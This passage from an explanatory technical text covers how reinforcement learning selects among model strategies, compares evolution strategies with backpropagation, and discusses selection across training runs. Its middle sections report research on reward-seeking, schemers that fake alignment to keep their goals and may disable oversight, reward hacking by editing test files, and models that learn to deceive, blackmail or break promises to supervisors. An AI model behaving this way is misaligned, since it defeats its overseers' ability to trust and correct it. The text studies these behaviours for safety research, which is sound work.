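where r̄ is the mean reward. In the replicator equation, a type grows at the rate rᵢ − r̄, without the factor pᵢ. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace several weaknesses of policy gradients to this one factor.

| Strategy | Probability | Reward | Push on score, policy gradient | Growth rate, replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 0.90 | 0.5 | −0.0126 | −0.014 |
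| Better | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.0077 | 0.086 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0049 | 0.486 |

The policy gradient pushes the best strategy up less than the merely better one, because the model rarely uses the best one. If training continues in tiny steps, the better strategy's share rises from 9 to about 64 per cent before the best one overtakes it. Under the replicator equation, the better strategy's share never exceeds 13 per cent.

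Hennes and colleagues use a coin game to show how much the extra factor pᵢ can slow learning. A policy-gradient learner wins a round by matching its opponent, who chooses heads for the first 40 per cent of the game and tails after that. By the time the opponent switches, the learner almost always chooses heads, so its score for tails rises very slowly. When the researchers added a third option that always loses, the learner's shortfall against a player who chose tails throughout grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of a method based on replicator dynamics stayed constant. Lack of information did not cause the difference, because both learners saw what every option would have earned in each round. A one-line change to the code fixes the problem by removing the factor.

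Language models also learn the reward only for what they try, so they can miss the best strategy. If a model uses that strategy in 1 per cent of attempts, the chance that it never does so in 64 attempts is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53 per cent. Developers can help by making a rare strategy more common before RL starts. If a few demonstrations raised the best strategy's share from 1 to 5 per cent of attempts, at the expense of the habitual one, the push on it would grow nearly fivefold, to 0.023.

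The example gives each strategy a separate score. In a real network the strategies share weights, so rewarding one can strengthen another that the model has never tried, much as happens in emergent misalignment.

### A lead that grows by itself

Natural selection does not change the relative numbers of two equally fit types; only drift does. The plain policy gradient, however, favours whichever of two equally rewarded strategies is already more common. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that if two strategies both earn the highest reward, the one that starts ahead keeps increasing its lead.

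Suppose two strategies each earn a reward of 1 and start at 20 and 10 per cent, while a third earns nothing and starts at 70 per cent. By the time the third has fallen to 1 per cent, the first two are at about 92.5 and 6.5 per cent. The ratio between them has risen from 2:1 to about 14:1, although they always earned the same reward. Under the replicator equation, it would have stayed at 2:1.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses "rich-get-richer" for a process in which the final solution can depend on which strategies a model happens to explore first. A behaviour may therefore be common after RL because the model explored it early, rather than because it earned a higher reward.

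### Selecting among policies a model already has

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model in which this kind of selection is easy to see. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice questions, each labelled A or B, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The two sets of questions were identical except for the label. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

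The researchers then applied RL to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of character. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on those labelled B. Training on the B questions had the opposite effect. RL had selected a character that refused to answer questions with the other label, although the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

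In another version, three characters each answered questions dated up to a different year and refused later ones. At first the model mostly played the character that stopped at 2024. RL on questions from 2025 brought the next character to 81 per cent, and RL on questions from 2026 brought the last to 96 per cent. Each round fixed the model's accuracy on questions from the year it covered, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero.

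This is variational change in Levins and Lewontin's sense, since RL mostly changes how common each character is. But the researchers put the characters into the model themselves and gave them names that made them easy to track. The experiment shows what RL does to a model that contains distinct policies, but not how closely ordinary language models resemble such a model.

### The behavioural selection model

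In December 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more general account of this kind, the behavioural selection model. Its units are cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI model that affect what it does. A pattern may be as narrow as a habit of closing every bracket or as broad as a desire for high scores. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI model would act without it. The central claim is that a pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that gets the pattern reinforced.

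To judge whether reinforcement learning would select a possible motivation, one can work out what it would make the model do during training, then trace how those actions would affect the motivation's influence on the finished model. For example, a coding agent's reward might depend on the tests its programs pass, and 5 per cent of those tests might be wrong. An agent that cares only about writing correct code will fail the wrong tests, so the motivation its developers intended earns less than the maximum reward, and three other kinds of motivation can earn more.

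Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected, such as influence over how the deployed model behaves. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means to an end. Schemers want something that selection would help them get later, such as long-term power, and they pursue reward in training so that they are deployed with their goals intact. A kludge is a collection of narrower drives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and flattering the user in conversation, that together earn the maximum reward on the training tasks.

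These motivations can produce identical behaviour during training, and reward then cannot separate them. One of the model's authors later stressed in a clarification why the difference still matters. An agent that cheats on tests out of narrow habit is unlikely to attempt anything very new. A capable reward-seeker has reason to use any method of getting reward that becomes available, and a schemer may try to disable human oversight when it can. Developers could distinguish some of these cases by credibly offering high reward for harmful behaviour. A pure reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that developers would then try to remove the tendency, while an agent that wanted influence after training would have reason to refuse.

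Unlike the other two, a kludge may also contain no drive suited to an unfamiliar task. An agent that wants reward can still work out what would earn it. Varied training should therefore favour general motivations, unless developers use so few kinds of reward that a handful of drives covers them all.

### How much the starting point matters

The behavioural selection model combines selection with a prior, which is everything besides reward that makes some patterns more likely than others. The prior currently comes mainly from pretraining, since a model begins RL with the habits it learned from text.

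The comparison with Bayesian statistics is exact under the replicator equation. With fixed rewards, the probability of a strategy after time t is proportional to

pᵢ(0) × e^(rᵢt).

This has the form of Bayes's rule, with the starting probability as the prior and accumulated reward as the evidence. In the coding example, suppose the intended motivation receives a reward of 0.95 and a motivation to pass every test receives 1. If the second motivation starts at 1 per cent, it reaches 50 per cent after 92 units of time. If it starts at one in a million, it takes 276 units, only three times as long.

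Rarity slows a strategy's rise far more under the plain policy gradient, because of the extra factor pᵢ. Starting at one in a million instead of 1 per cent makes the same rise take more than 9,000 times as long. Practical methods rescale their updates, and strategies share weights, so the exact figure won't apply to a real training run. But the effect helps explain why many models probably never try, and so never learn, some forms of cheating that would have increased their reward during RL.

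A prior can also favour goals that a network can represent simply or act on with little reasoning. A prior towards less reasoning counts against schemers, which have to work out why reward serves their goal before they pursue reward. However, a common argument holds that many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, while only a few goals would make it seek reward for its own sake, so training is more likely to produce a schemer.

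Critics reply that such counting is meaningless without a theory of which goals networks learn easily. The experiment on rules with seven binary inputs, described in the previous section, supports them, because a count that treated all rules as equal would have been badly wrong. But the experiment also showed that complex rules can be more probable as a group when the bias towards simplicity is weaker. The number of goals of each kind can therefore matter, but only if each goal is weighted by how readily training produces it, and nobody yet knows those weights for a language model's goals.

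### A toy scaling law for reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* turns the argument about varied training into equations. In the model, every attempt at a task either involves reasoning about what the reward process wants or relies on a skill specific to that task. If the first kind has probability p, the expected reward is

p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill).

RL raises p when the reward-seeking skill is higher than the local skill. Each skill also improves with use, at its own rate. On a single task, RL can select reward-seeking because it works better from the start or because it improves fast enough to catch up. Otherwise the local skill gets nearly all the practice, and reward-seeking soon has no advantage.

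Adding tasks changes the result if what the model learns about reward-seeking on one task carries over to others. Suppose that 5 per cent carries over to each other task, while local skills don't transfer at all. With 100 tasks, reward-seeking then gets about six times as much effective practice on each task as it would alone, while local skills get no extra. Reward-seeking can therefore take over once the number of tasks passes a critical value. This value is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Simulations with tasks that differed gave a similar pattern.

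The author warns against taking the details seriously. The equations assume, for example, that getting better at a task itself does nothing to improve reward-seeking on it, which is probably false. Commenters added that the model includes no penalty for learning or using a skill, and that some skills that transfer widely, such as arithmetic, have nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety in training should favour any skill that transfers, so the prediction depends on reward-seeking transferring better than competence at the tasks themselves. The author proposes measuring this in small language models built for the purpose.

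In reply to another comment, the author clarified that the model distinguishes reasoning about reward from merely acting in ways that earn it, and does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A reward-seeker could behave well in a new situation if it reasoned about what a good reward process would reward there.

### Testing whether RL selects for reward-seeking

A reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave alike whenever the reward matches what developers want, so a test has to make the reward conflict with what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewarded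 honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The more the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of what each one's grader was said to reward, the more the original model was seeking reward.

The researchers ran this test on versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in an RL run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job.

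| Point in the RL run | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check whether later versions of the model had simply absorbed the documents better, the researchers also used documents in which pairs of authorities disagreed over trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership or European law. When two of the other authorities disagreed, the gap between how often the model followed each changed comparatively little. If the model had just absorbed the documents better, those gaps would have widened too.

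The team then tested models that had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task. These models had learned to edit the files that tested their code. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building a list from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

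These results are hard to explain as a kludge of narrow tricks, because a habit of editing test files wouldn't lead a model to change its coding style. They don't distinguish reward-seekers from schemers, since both would follow the grader while it has power over them. The evidence for a rise during training also comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks, and on some of these the rise was small or uncertain. It is good evidence that RL can select for reward-seeking, but little evidence of how often it will.

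### Training on written principles

Developers also shape motivations with text. Anthropic trains its models partly on documents about the character they should have, and OpenAI teaches some of its models a written specification of how to behave. Critics object that the behavioural selection model fits this kind of training poorly, because the developer describes the desired motivation directly instead of rewarding actions and leaving the motivation unspecified. Redwood answers that the behavioural selection model covers any cause that gives a pattern influence, including a developer's choice of text. This answer is consistent but makes the model less informative, because tracing which behaviour earns reward no longer predicts the resulting motivation.

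In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether text can control what a model learns from later RL. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also became more willing to deceive users, blackmail people or frame a colleague. Five training runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on an average of ten measures of such behaviour.

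A prompt during RL that described reward hacking as acceptable largely prevented this spread, although the models still learned to cheat. The researchers then tried to get the same effect by training the model, before RL, on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to approve of hacking and defended this view when challenged. Yet after RL without the prompt, four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, which was worse than without the documents. The documents alone had already raised the score on a test about blackmail to stop a monitoring system, but the difference after RL remained when the researchers left that test out.

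In a further experiment, documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences did work as intended, and the model used such reasoning much more often after RL. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model learns in pretraining. They tested only one model on one set of problems, with much less text than a leading developer might use, so larger efforts may succeed where theirs failed.

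Similar cheating earned reward with and without the special prompt, but it affected the model's wider behaviour very differently in the two cases. So knowing which behaviour RL selects is not enough to predict the motivation that comes with it. Written principles clearly can change that motivation, but a model saying it agrees with them is weak evidence that its motivation has changed.

### Reflection and culture

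According to the later clarification of the behavioural selection model, a larger omission is that a capable AI may reason about its own goals and revise them. Its author thinks this could be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Humans are a precedent, since selection in the ancestral environment explains only part of what people want today, and culture explains much of it. AI systems that share memories or write notes for one another could similarly pass on ideas, which would spread for reasons that no training reward controls.

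Current models are poor candidates for this because they tend to lose coherence and accumulate errors over very long tasks. The behavioural selection model should therefore predict best for a system that has just finished RL and starts each task afresh. It will probably be less reliable for one that keeps memories between tasks or continues learning during deployment.

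## Choosing between backpropagation and evolutionary search for training weights

Developers can train a network's weights by backpropagation or by evolutionary search. The main evolutionary method for large networks is evolution strategies (ES). ES can train all the weights of a model with billions of them, at least for fine-tuning, though most researchers assumed until 2025 that it could not. It often needs more computation than backpropagation and may damage skills the model already had.

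### One step of evolution strategies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use a simple version of the algorithm. Each step makes N copies of the model and adds random noise to every weight. The noise in copy i is σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of normally distributed random numbers with variance 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. Every copy attempts the same problems and gets a score. The algorithm subtracts the average score from each one and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the normalised scores Zᵢ. It then discards the copies and moves the original weights by

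Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where α is the learning rate.

The two-weight network from the first section has weights of 0.5 and 1 and a loss of 4. If σ is 0.1, α is 0.05 and the three perturbations are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the copies have losses of 2.82, 4.84 and 4.41. Lower losses get higher scores, so the normalised scores are 1.38, −0.94 and −0.44. The weights move by 0.039 and 0.030, and the loss falls to about 3.57. The two copies that were worse than the original still helped, because the step moved away from them.

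Evolution strategies (ES) need more computation than backpropagation. A forward pass, which produces the model's output, takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and a backward pass takes about four more. An ordinary training step therefore takes about six operations per weight per token, while an ES step with 30 copies of the model takes about 60 on the same batch. The gap can be narrower in reinforcement learning, where policy-gradient methods such as GRPO also need many answers to each question. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) count eight operations per weight for each token of an answer in GRPO and two in ES.

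Evolution strategies (ES) need much less memory than backpropagation, which has to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. With common number formats, a model of 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes, its gradient another 14, and Adam's two running averages 56. ES need the 14 gigabytes for the weights and little else. Qiu and colleagues store only the random seed for the noise. They regenerate the noise one layer at a time to perturb the weights, then subtract it after scoring the model. Parallel machines need to exchange only seeds and scores. *EA4LLM* (2025) reports that ES cut GPU memory use more than fourfold for models with at least 4 billion weights.

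### Results on language models

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues showed that evolution strategies (ES) could compete with reinforcement learning on control tasks and Atari games. That work and the digit-recognition experiments by Zhang and colleagues revived interest in ES for networks of up to a few million weights. But both studies used populations of a thousand or more, which suggested that training a network with billions of weights would require impossibly many copies of it.

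Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30. They fine-tuned all the weights of seven open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each, on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. On average, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings and 17.9 for PPO, an older policy-gradient method. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent with ES but never passed 0.5 per cent with the other methods.

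Other groups have since repeated the comparison, including Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* and Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. The table gives accuracy on Countdown.

| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
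| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Hoy and colleagues | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion weights | Sarkar and colleagues | 35% | 23% |

For the Llama model, the two ES scores are nearly the same, but the second GRPO score is more than twice the first. Much of the original advantage of ES probably came from a weak GRPO baseline, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model and used one setting for ES throughout. On three other sets of mathematics problems, Abdi and colleagues found that the two methods scored within about four points of each other and that GRPO was ahead in five of six comparisons.

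Qiu and colleagues also report that ES usually reached the same accuracy as RL with less than a fifth of the training examples. Hoy and colleagues, by contrast, scored 600,000 answers per task in their 100-step ES runs, against about 40,000 for GRPO, and the ES runs used 3.7 times as much computation. Extending ES to 300 steps raised its Countdown accuracy to 78.6 per cent but used 11 times as much computation as GRPO.

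Sarkar and colleagues gave ES and GRPO the same hardware and time, and ES did better because they had made it much faster. Ordinary ES runs inefficiently on GPUs because every copy of the model has its own full set of weights. In a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, one perturbation contains 16.8 million random numbers. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each perturbation from two lists of 4,096 random numbers, multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. All the copies can then share one large multiplication by the original weights, and each adds its own correction, which takes little compute. On one GPU, EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers at a time, while GRPO generated 64.

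RWKV-7 is a recurrent model, chosen because it needs little memory per answer, so this result may make ES look better than it would on other models. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO. EGGROLL also raised the score of a 14-billion-weight RWKV model from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. That result has no GRPO comparison, because the extra memory Adam needs made GRPO infeasible on the same machines.

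### Why 30 copies can be enough

By the earlier formula N/(N + d), a step based on 30 perturbations in a model with 7 billion weights is almost at right angles to the gradient. For every unit it moves the model along the gradient, it moves it about 15,000 units in other directions. *Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from this kind of geometry that direct ES is ineffective and unstable at this scale, and that the search needs far fewer dimensions.

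The geometry is right, but sideways movement does harm only where the score curves. One measure of how many directions curve is the effective dimension,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the curvature in direction i. If 100 directions curve equally and all the others are flat, the effective dimension is 100, however many weights the model has.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, use curvature to work out how many copies ES needs. In their model, the expected gain from moving along the gradient does not depend on N. The sideways movement costs

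(α²/2N) × total curvature,

so extra copies help only by reducing this cost. Once it is small, they add almost nothing.

Suppose the copies score 10 percentage points below the original on average. With α at half of σ, as in these experiments, and 30 copies, the step is about one-eleventh as long as a perturbation. The harm from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the step loses about 1/120 of the 10 points, or 0.08. If movement along the gradient gains 0.5 points, the model improves by 0.42. With three copies, the model would lose 0.83 points to curvature and get worse. With 300, it would improve by 0.49, but the step would take ten times as much computation as with 30.

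The same arithmetic explains the paradox in the title. Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 800 Sudoku or Countdown problems. From partway through training, nearly every perturbed copy scored below the original, yet the original kept improving. The copies still differed in how far below it they scored. When the researchers tried the same 300 perturbations at several sizes, those that did relatively well at a large size also tended to do well at a small one.

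Smaller perturbations produced more copies that beat the original, but they slowed training. Tiny changes to the weights alter some answers almost at random, and with a small σ this noise hides the differences between good and bad directions. Moving towards only the best of the 30 copies, with the move scaled down to the length of a normal step, also worked less well than averaging them all. Using more than about 30 copies did not increase the improvement per step any further, as the model predicted.

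Hoy and colleagues tested how flat the score is. Normalising the scores practically fixes the length of each step, so the distance the weights move depends on whether successive steps accumulate or cancel out. If the score did not constrain the weights, their squared distance from the start after T steps should be α²Td/N. For 100 steps in a model with 4 billion weights, the predicted and measured distances were both 87. Over 500 steps, the rate of growth in two models stayed within 4 per cent of the prediction. A single reasoning task therefore leaves the weights almost unconstrained in nearly all directions.

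The choice also depends on the starting model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) finds that many random changes to a large pretrained model improve it on particular tasks, whereas improving changes are very rare around small models. This agrees with the early steps in Dailey and colleagues' runs, when a fair share of the copies still beat the original. In *Neural Thickets*, sampling perturbations once, keeping the best few and combining their outputs by vote was competitive with PPO, GRPO and ES.

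Populations smaller than thirty can sometimes work. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the failure of very small populations mainly to normalisation. With two copies, the normalised scores are always +1 and −1, whether the raw scores were 50 and 51 per cent or 10 and 90. Pass-or-fail rewards add to the problem because two copies often tie. With a finer score, such as the loss on each token, one pair of opposite perturbations can be enough.

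### Why pretraining costs more

Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent language model from random weights, using 16 sequences of text per step and populations from 2 to 1,048,576. Larger populations learned much more from the same text. The largest reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar size trained by backpropagation, but this took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The transformer was also trained with plain SGD, which usually trains such models worse than Adam does, so the comparison favours evolution strategies.

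Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, fixed the amount of computation instead of the amount of text. They trained models of 8.4 million weights for about 150 GPU-hours each, using a method closely related to ES. With 64, 256 and 1,024 perturbations per step, the losses were 2.00, 2.11 and 2.00 nats per byte (a nat is 1.44 bits). More perturbations made each step more accurate but left time for fewer steps. Splitting the model into two halves and training each on its own part of the text gave a lower loss of 1.76, because noise in one half no longer disturbed the other. Their run of EGGROLL reached a loss of 2.21.

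So a large population helps when text is scarce and computation is plentiful, but otherwise it is not worth the extra computation. It is also not strictly necessary. *EA4LLM* reports a steadily falling loss in pretraining with 30 copies, for models of up to 32 billion weights, although larger populations did better and a falling loss is a much weaker result than a competitive one. Dailey and colleagues used only 16 copies to train a network of 60,000 weights to recognise digits from a random start.

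Chaubard and colleagues calculate that computation per step must grow with the square of the number of weights to keep the gradient estimate equally accurate. Going from 8 million weights to 8 billion would then multiply the computation per step by a million, compared with a thousand for backpropagation on the same batch. This may be an overestimate if most directions are flat, as they are in fine-tuning. But far more directions probably matter in pretraining, because the model has to learn grammar, facts and everything else at once.

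### Scoring a cloud instead of a point

SGD improves the score at one setting of the weights, while ES improves the average score of copies scattered around that setting. This average can have a slope where the score itself is flat. Suppose a model passes a test if one weight is above zero and fails otherwise. At −0.001, a tiny change to the weight doesn't affect the result. But with σ = 0.001, 16 per cent of the copies pass, and 18 per cent would pass if the weight moved to −0.0009, so ES can move the weight in that direction.

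A cloud also loses less score on a broad peak than on a narrow one. Near a peak, the copies score below the centre by an average of σ²/2 times the total curvature. Suppose one peak has a score of 95 per cent and a total curvature of 400,000, and another has a score of 90 per cent and a total curvature of 100,000. With σ = 0.001, the copies average 75 per cent around the first peak and 85 per cent around the second, so ES favours the second. With σ = 0.0003, they average about 93 and 90 per cent, so ES favours the first. The size of σ has much the same effect here as the mutation rate had for the digital organisms. If the curvature were the same everywhere, every point would lose the same amount, and ES would not favour broad peaks.

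Lehman and colleagues confirmed this kind of robustness in 2018 with a network of nearly 167,000 weights. Models trained by ES withstood random changes to their weights better than models trained by a method that estimated the gradient at a single point. That should help if someone later rounds the weights or fine-tunes the model, but it doesn't imply that the model handles unusual inputs better.

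Qiu and colleagues think that evolution strategies (ES) also make reward hacking less likely because, they argue, small changes to the weights of a hacked solution usually lower its reward. They rewarded a model for short answers. With little or no penalty for straying from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols. ES had no such penalty and never produced these strings in four runs at each setting. This is thin evidence from a single task. Many slightly different models could carry out a trick such as editing the test files, so that kind of hack could easily occupy a broad peak in reward.

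### Effects on older skills

The cloud of perturbed weights in ES protects only the abilities that the score measures. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. ES moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did and changed nearly all of them, whereas about 95 per cent of GRPO's changes were negligible.

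Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, using either ES or GRPO. ES reduced the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 78.3. On an instruction-following test, however, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Accuracy on Countdown, the first task, fell under ES from about 75 to 65 per cent by the end of the sequence, although the three runs varied widely. Under GRPO, it stayed near 70 per cent.

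The random walk is a good explanation, because a direction that is flat for Countdown may not be flat for chemistry, and ES drifts along it anyway. The distance it drifts grows with the square root of T/N, where T is the number of steps and N is the number of copies, so stopping after a quarter of the steps or using four times as many copies would halve it.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, reports less forgetting with ES than with RL. On three sets of mathematics problems, a model fine-tuned by ES lost 24 problems that the original could solve and gained 84. A publicly available RL version lost 106 and gained 52. Both versions had trained on mathematics, so the result shows that ES preserved more of the skill it was training, but not how either method affected other skills.

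### More attempts, more correct answers

Hayes and colleagues mainly studied coverage, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. A model that always solves 70 of 100 problems and never solves the rest scores 70 per cent however many attempts it gets. A model with a 60 per cent chance on every problem scores lower with one attempt but reaches 97 per cent with four.

RL tends to produce the first kind of model and ES the second. On school mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, ES typically matched RL at two attempts and did better with more. The same pattern appeared on harder problems with models of up to 32 billion weights. With enough attempts, several RL models did worse than the models they had started from, which never happened with ES. On more than a quarter of the problems that RL had lost, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time.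 *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that ES has broader coverage than GRPO.

The scoring rule may partly explain this. Qiu and colleagues' program, which Hayes and colleagues also used, scores each copy on the answer it gets by always choosing the most likely next token. Once a copy produces the correct answer, making that answer more probable doesn't raise its score. Policy-gradient training samples answers, so raising the probability of a correct answer from 60 to 99 per cent still increases the expected reward. If this is the main cause, a different scoring rule for RL might preserve coverage too.

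### A procedure for choosing

If the loss is differentiable with respect to the weights, backpropagation should be the default. If the score is a reward for the model's answers, a policy gradient can still use it, as it could in the experiment on models judging their own knowledge. ES becomes the natural choice when the model itself is not differentiable, for instance because its weights are integers or because it passes data through an ordinary program partway through its computation.

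Evolution strategies (ES) waste more information when feedback is more frequent. Backpropagation uses the error on every token, whereas ES reduces a whole batch to one number per perturbed copy of the model. If the only feedback is a pass or fail after thousands of tokens, a policy gradient also has little information to work with, so the two methods are much closer in how much they can learn from it.

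Close cases then depend on memory and on whether the model must keep its old skills. ES can train any model that the hardware can run, but *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that its heavy computation takes a long time when parallelism is limited. If the model must keep abilities that the score doesn't measure, GRPO is the safer choice on present evidence.

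Backpropagation is the better choice for pretraining because the loss is differentiable, every token provides feedback, and the model has no earlier skills to preserve. Evolutionary search would make sense only if memory or text were severely limited.

The choice is less clear for reasoning fine-tuning. GRPO is the better default for a general assistant, since it causes less forgetting and usually needs less computation. ES is worth trying if the model only just fits in memory, if it solves too few problems for RL to start improving it, or if users will sample many answers and check them automatically.

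ES is well suited to training networks with integer weights. Sarkar and colleagues converted a 7-billion-weight model to 8-bit integers, after which it could not solve any of their school mathematics problems. They then used EGGROLL to train the integer model to match the original's predictions, and it could solve some of the problems again. Engineers can also train a full-precision copy and round its weights afterwards, so it makes sense to compare the two methods before committing to ES.

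A wrong choice usually shows up during training, provided that someone measures more than the training score.

| What appears | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss falls under ES, but a short backpropagation run reaches the same value far more cheaply | The score has a slope and feedback is dense | Switch to backpropagation |
| GRPO makes no progress because all the answers to a question earn the same reward | The model almost never succeeds | Start with easier problems or demonstrations, or try ES |
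| The trained task has levelled off under ES while unrelated tests keep getting worse | The weights are drifting | Go back to an earlier version, or use more copies |
| First-attempt accuracy rises under RL, but the original model wins when both get many attempts | RL has narrowed the range of answers | Try ES if coverage matters |
| The original model stops improving under ES well below the accuracy expected | There are too few copies, or σ is too small or too large | Vary σ first, then add copies |

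Developers who try ES should also record the unperturbed model's score at every step. All 30 perturbed copies can score worse than that model even while it improves, so developers who look only at the copies may abandon a run that is working.

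## Locating the selection that acts above a single training run

Within a training run, SGD does nearly all the shaping by changing the model's weights. Developers choose the layers, learning rate, data and reward, usually by comparing several finished models, so selection among those models acts mainly on what SGD leaves fixed.

The table lists the levels from fastest to slowest. The numbers of rounds are rough, because practice varies widely.

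| Level | What varies | What counts as fitness | Who chooses | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD steps | Nothing in pretraining; the model's answers in RL | Loss or reward on a batch | The update rule | Thousands to millions per run |
| Checkpoints | Versions of the weights saved during one run | Scores on data outside the training set | Developers, or a script they wrote | Usually one choice among tens or hundreds |
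| Hyperparameter sweeps | Learning rate, batch size, data mixture, random seed | Final loss or benchmark score | Developers, or a tuning program | One to a few, with tens or hundreds of runs |
| Architectures and programs | Layer designs, training code, an agent's tools | Benchmark score, speed | Researchers, or a search program that uses their scoring rule | Tens to thousands |
| Model releases | Whole models and the recipes behind them | Test results, cost, expected sales | Company managers | A few a year per developer |
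| Use by customers and copying by rivals | Products, prompts, modified versions of open models | Purchases, downloads, imitation | Customers, hobbyists and competitors | Continuous, with no clear generations |

Checkpoints are a partial exception, because they differ in their weights. If accuracy on new data starts to fall after step 8,000, a developer can go back to the checkpoint from that step, even though the training loss was still improving. But the developer can choose only from versions that SGD passed through. Changing the learning rate or reward acts less directly, because SGD has to train another model before anyone can see the result.

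### The best of 100 runs

Choosing the best of 100 runs provides at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, compared with about a million from one pretraining step on a million tokens. If the runs' scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above, so a hundred times as much computation adds only about 1.4 standard deviations.

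Several small rounds of selection can do better than one large one. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so two rounds of ten can gain about 3.1 standard deviations with 20 runs, provided that the second round starts from the first winner's settings and varies them as widely as the first round did.

Some of the apparent gain is luck. Suppose the settings account for half the variance in scores, and random seeds and noisy tests account for the rest. By the livestock breeders' rule, a new model trained with the winning settings will then score about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, half the winner's 2.5.

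A few bits can still matter if the gradient supplies none about the trait. For example, developers may care how often a coding agent asks permission before deleting files during a week's work. The pretraining loss doesn't measure this, and RL episodes may be too short to include it, but developers could observe 100 finished agents and keep the most careful one. They could also change the trait by accident. If speed and carefulness have a correlation of −0.3, the fastest of 100 agents will be, on average, about 0.75 standard deviations less careful than the mean. This is a correlated response, as described by Lande's equation, and it occurs even if nobody measures carefulness.

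### Choosing on the same test again and again

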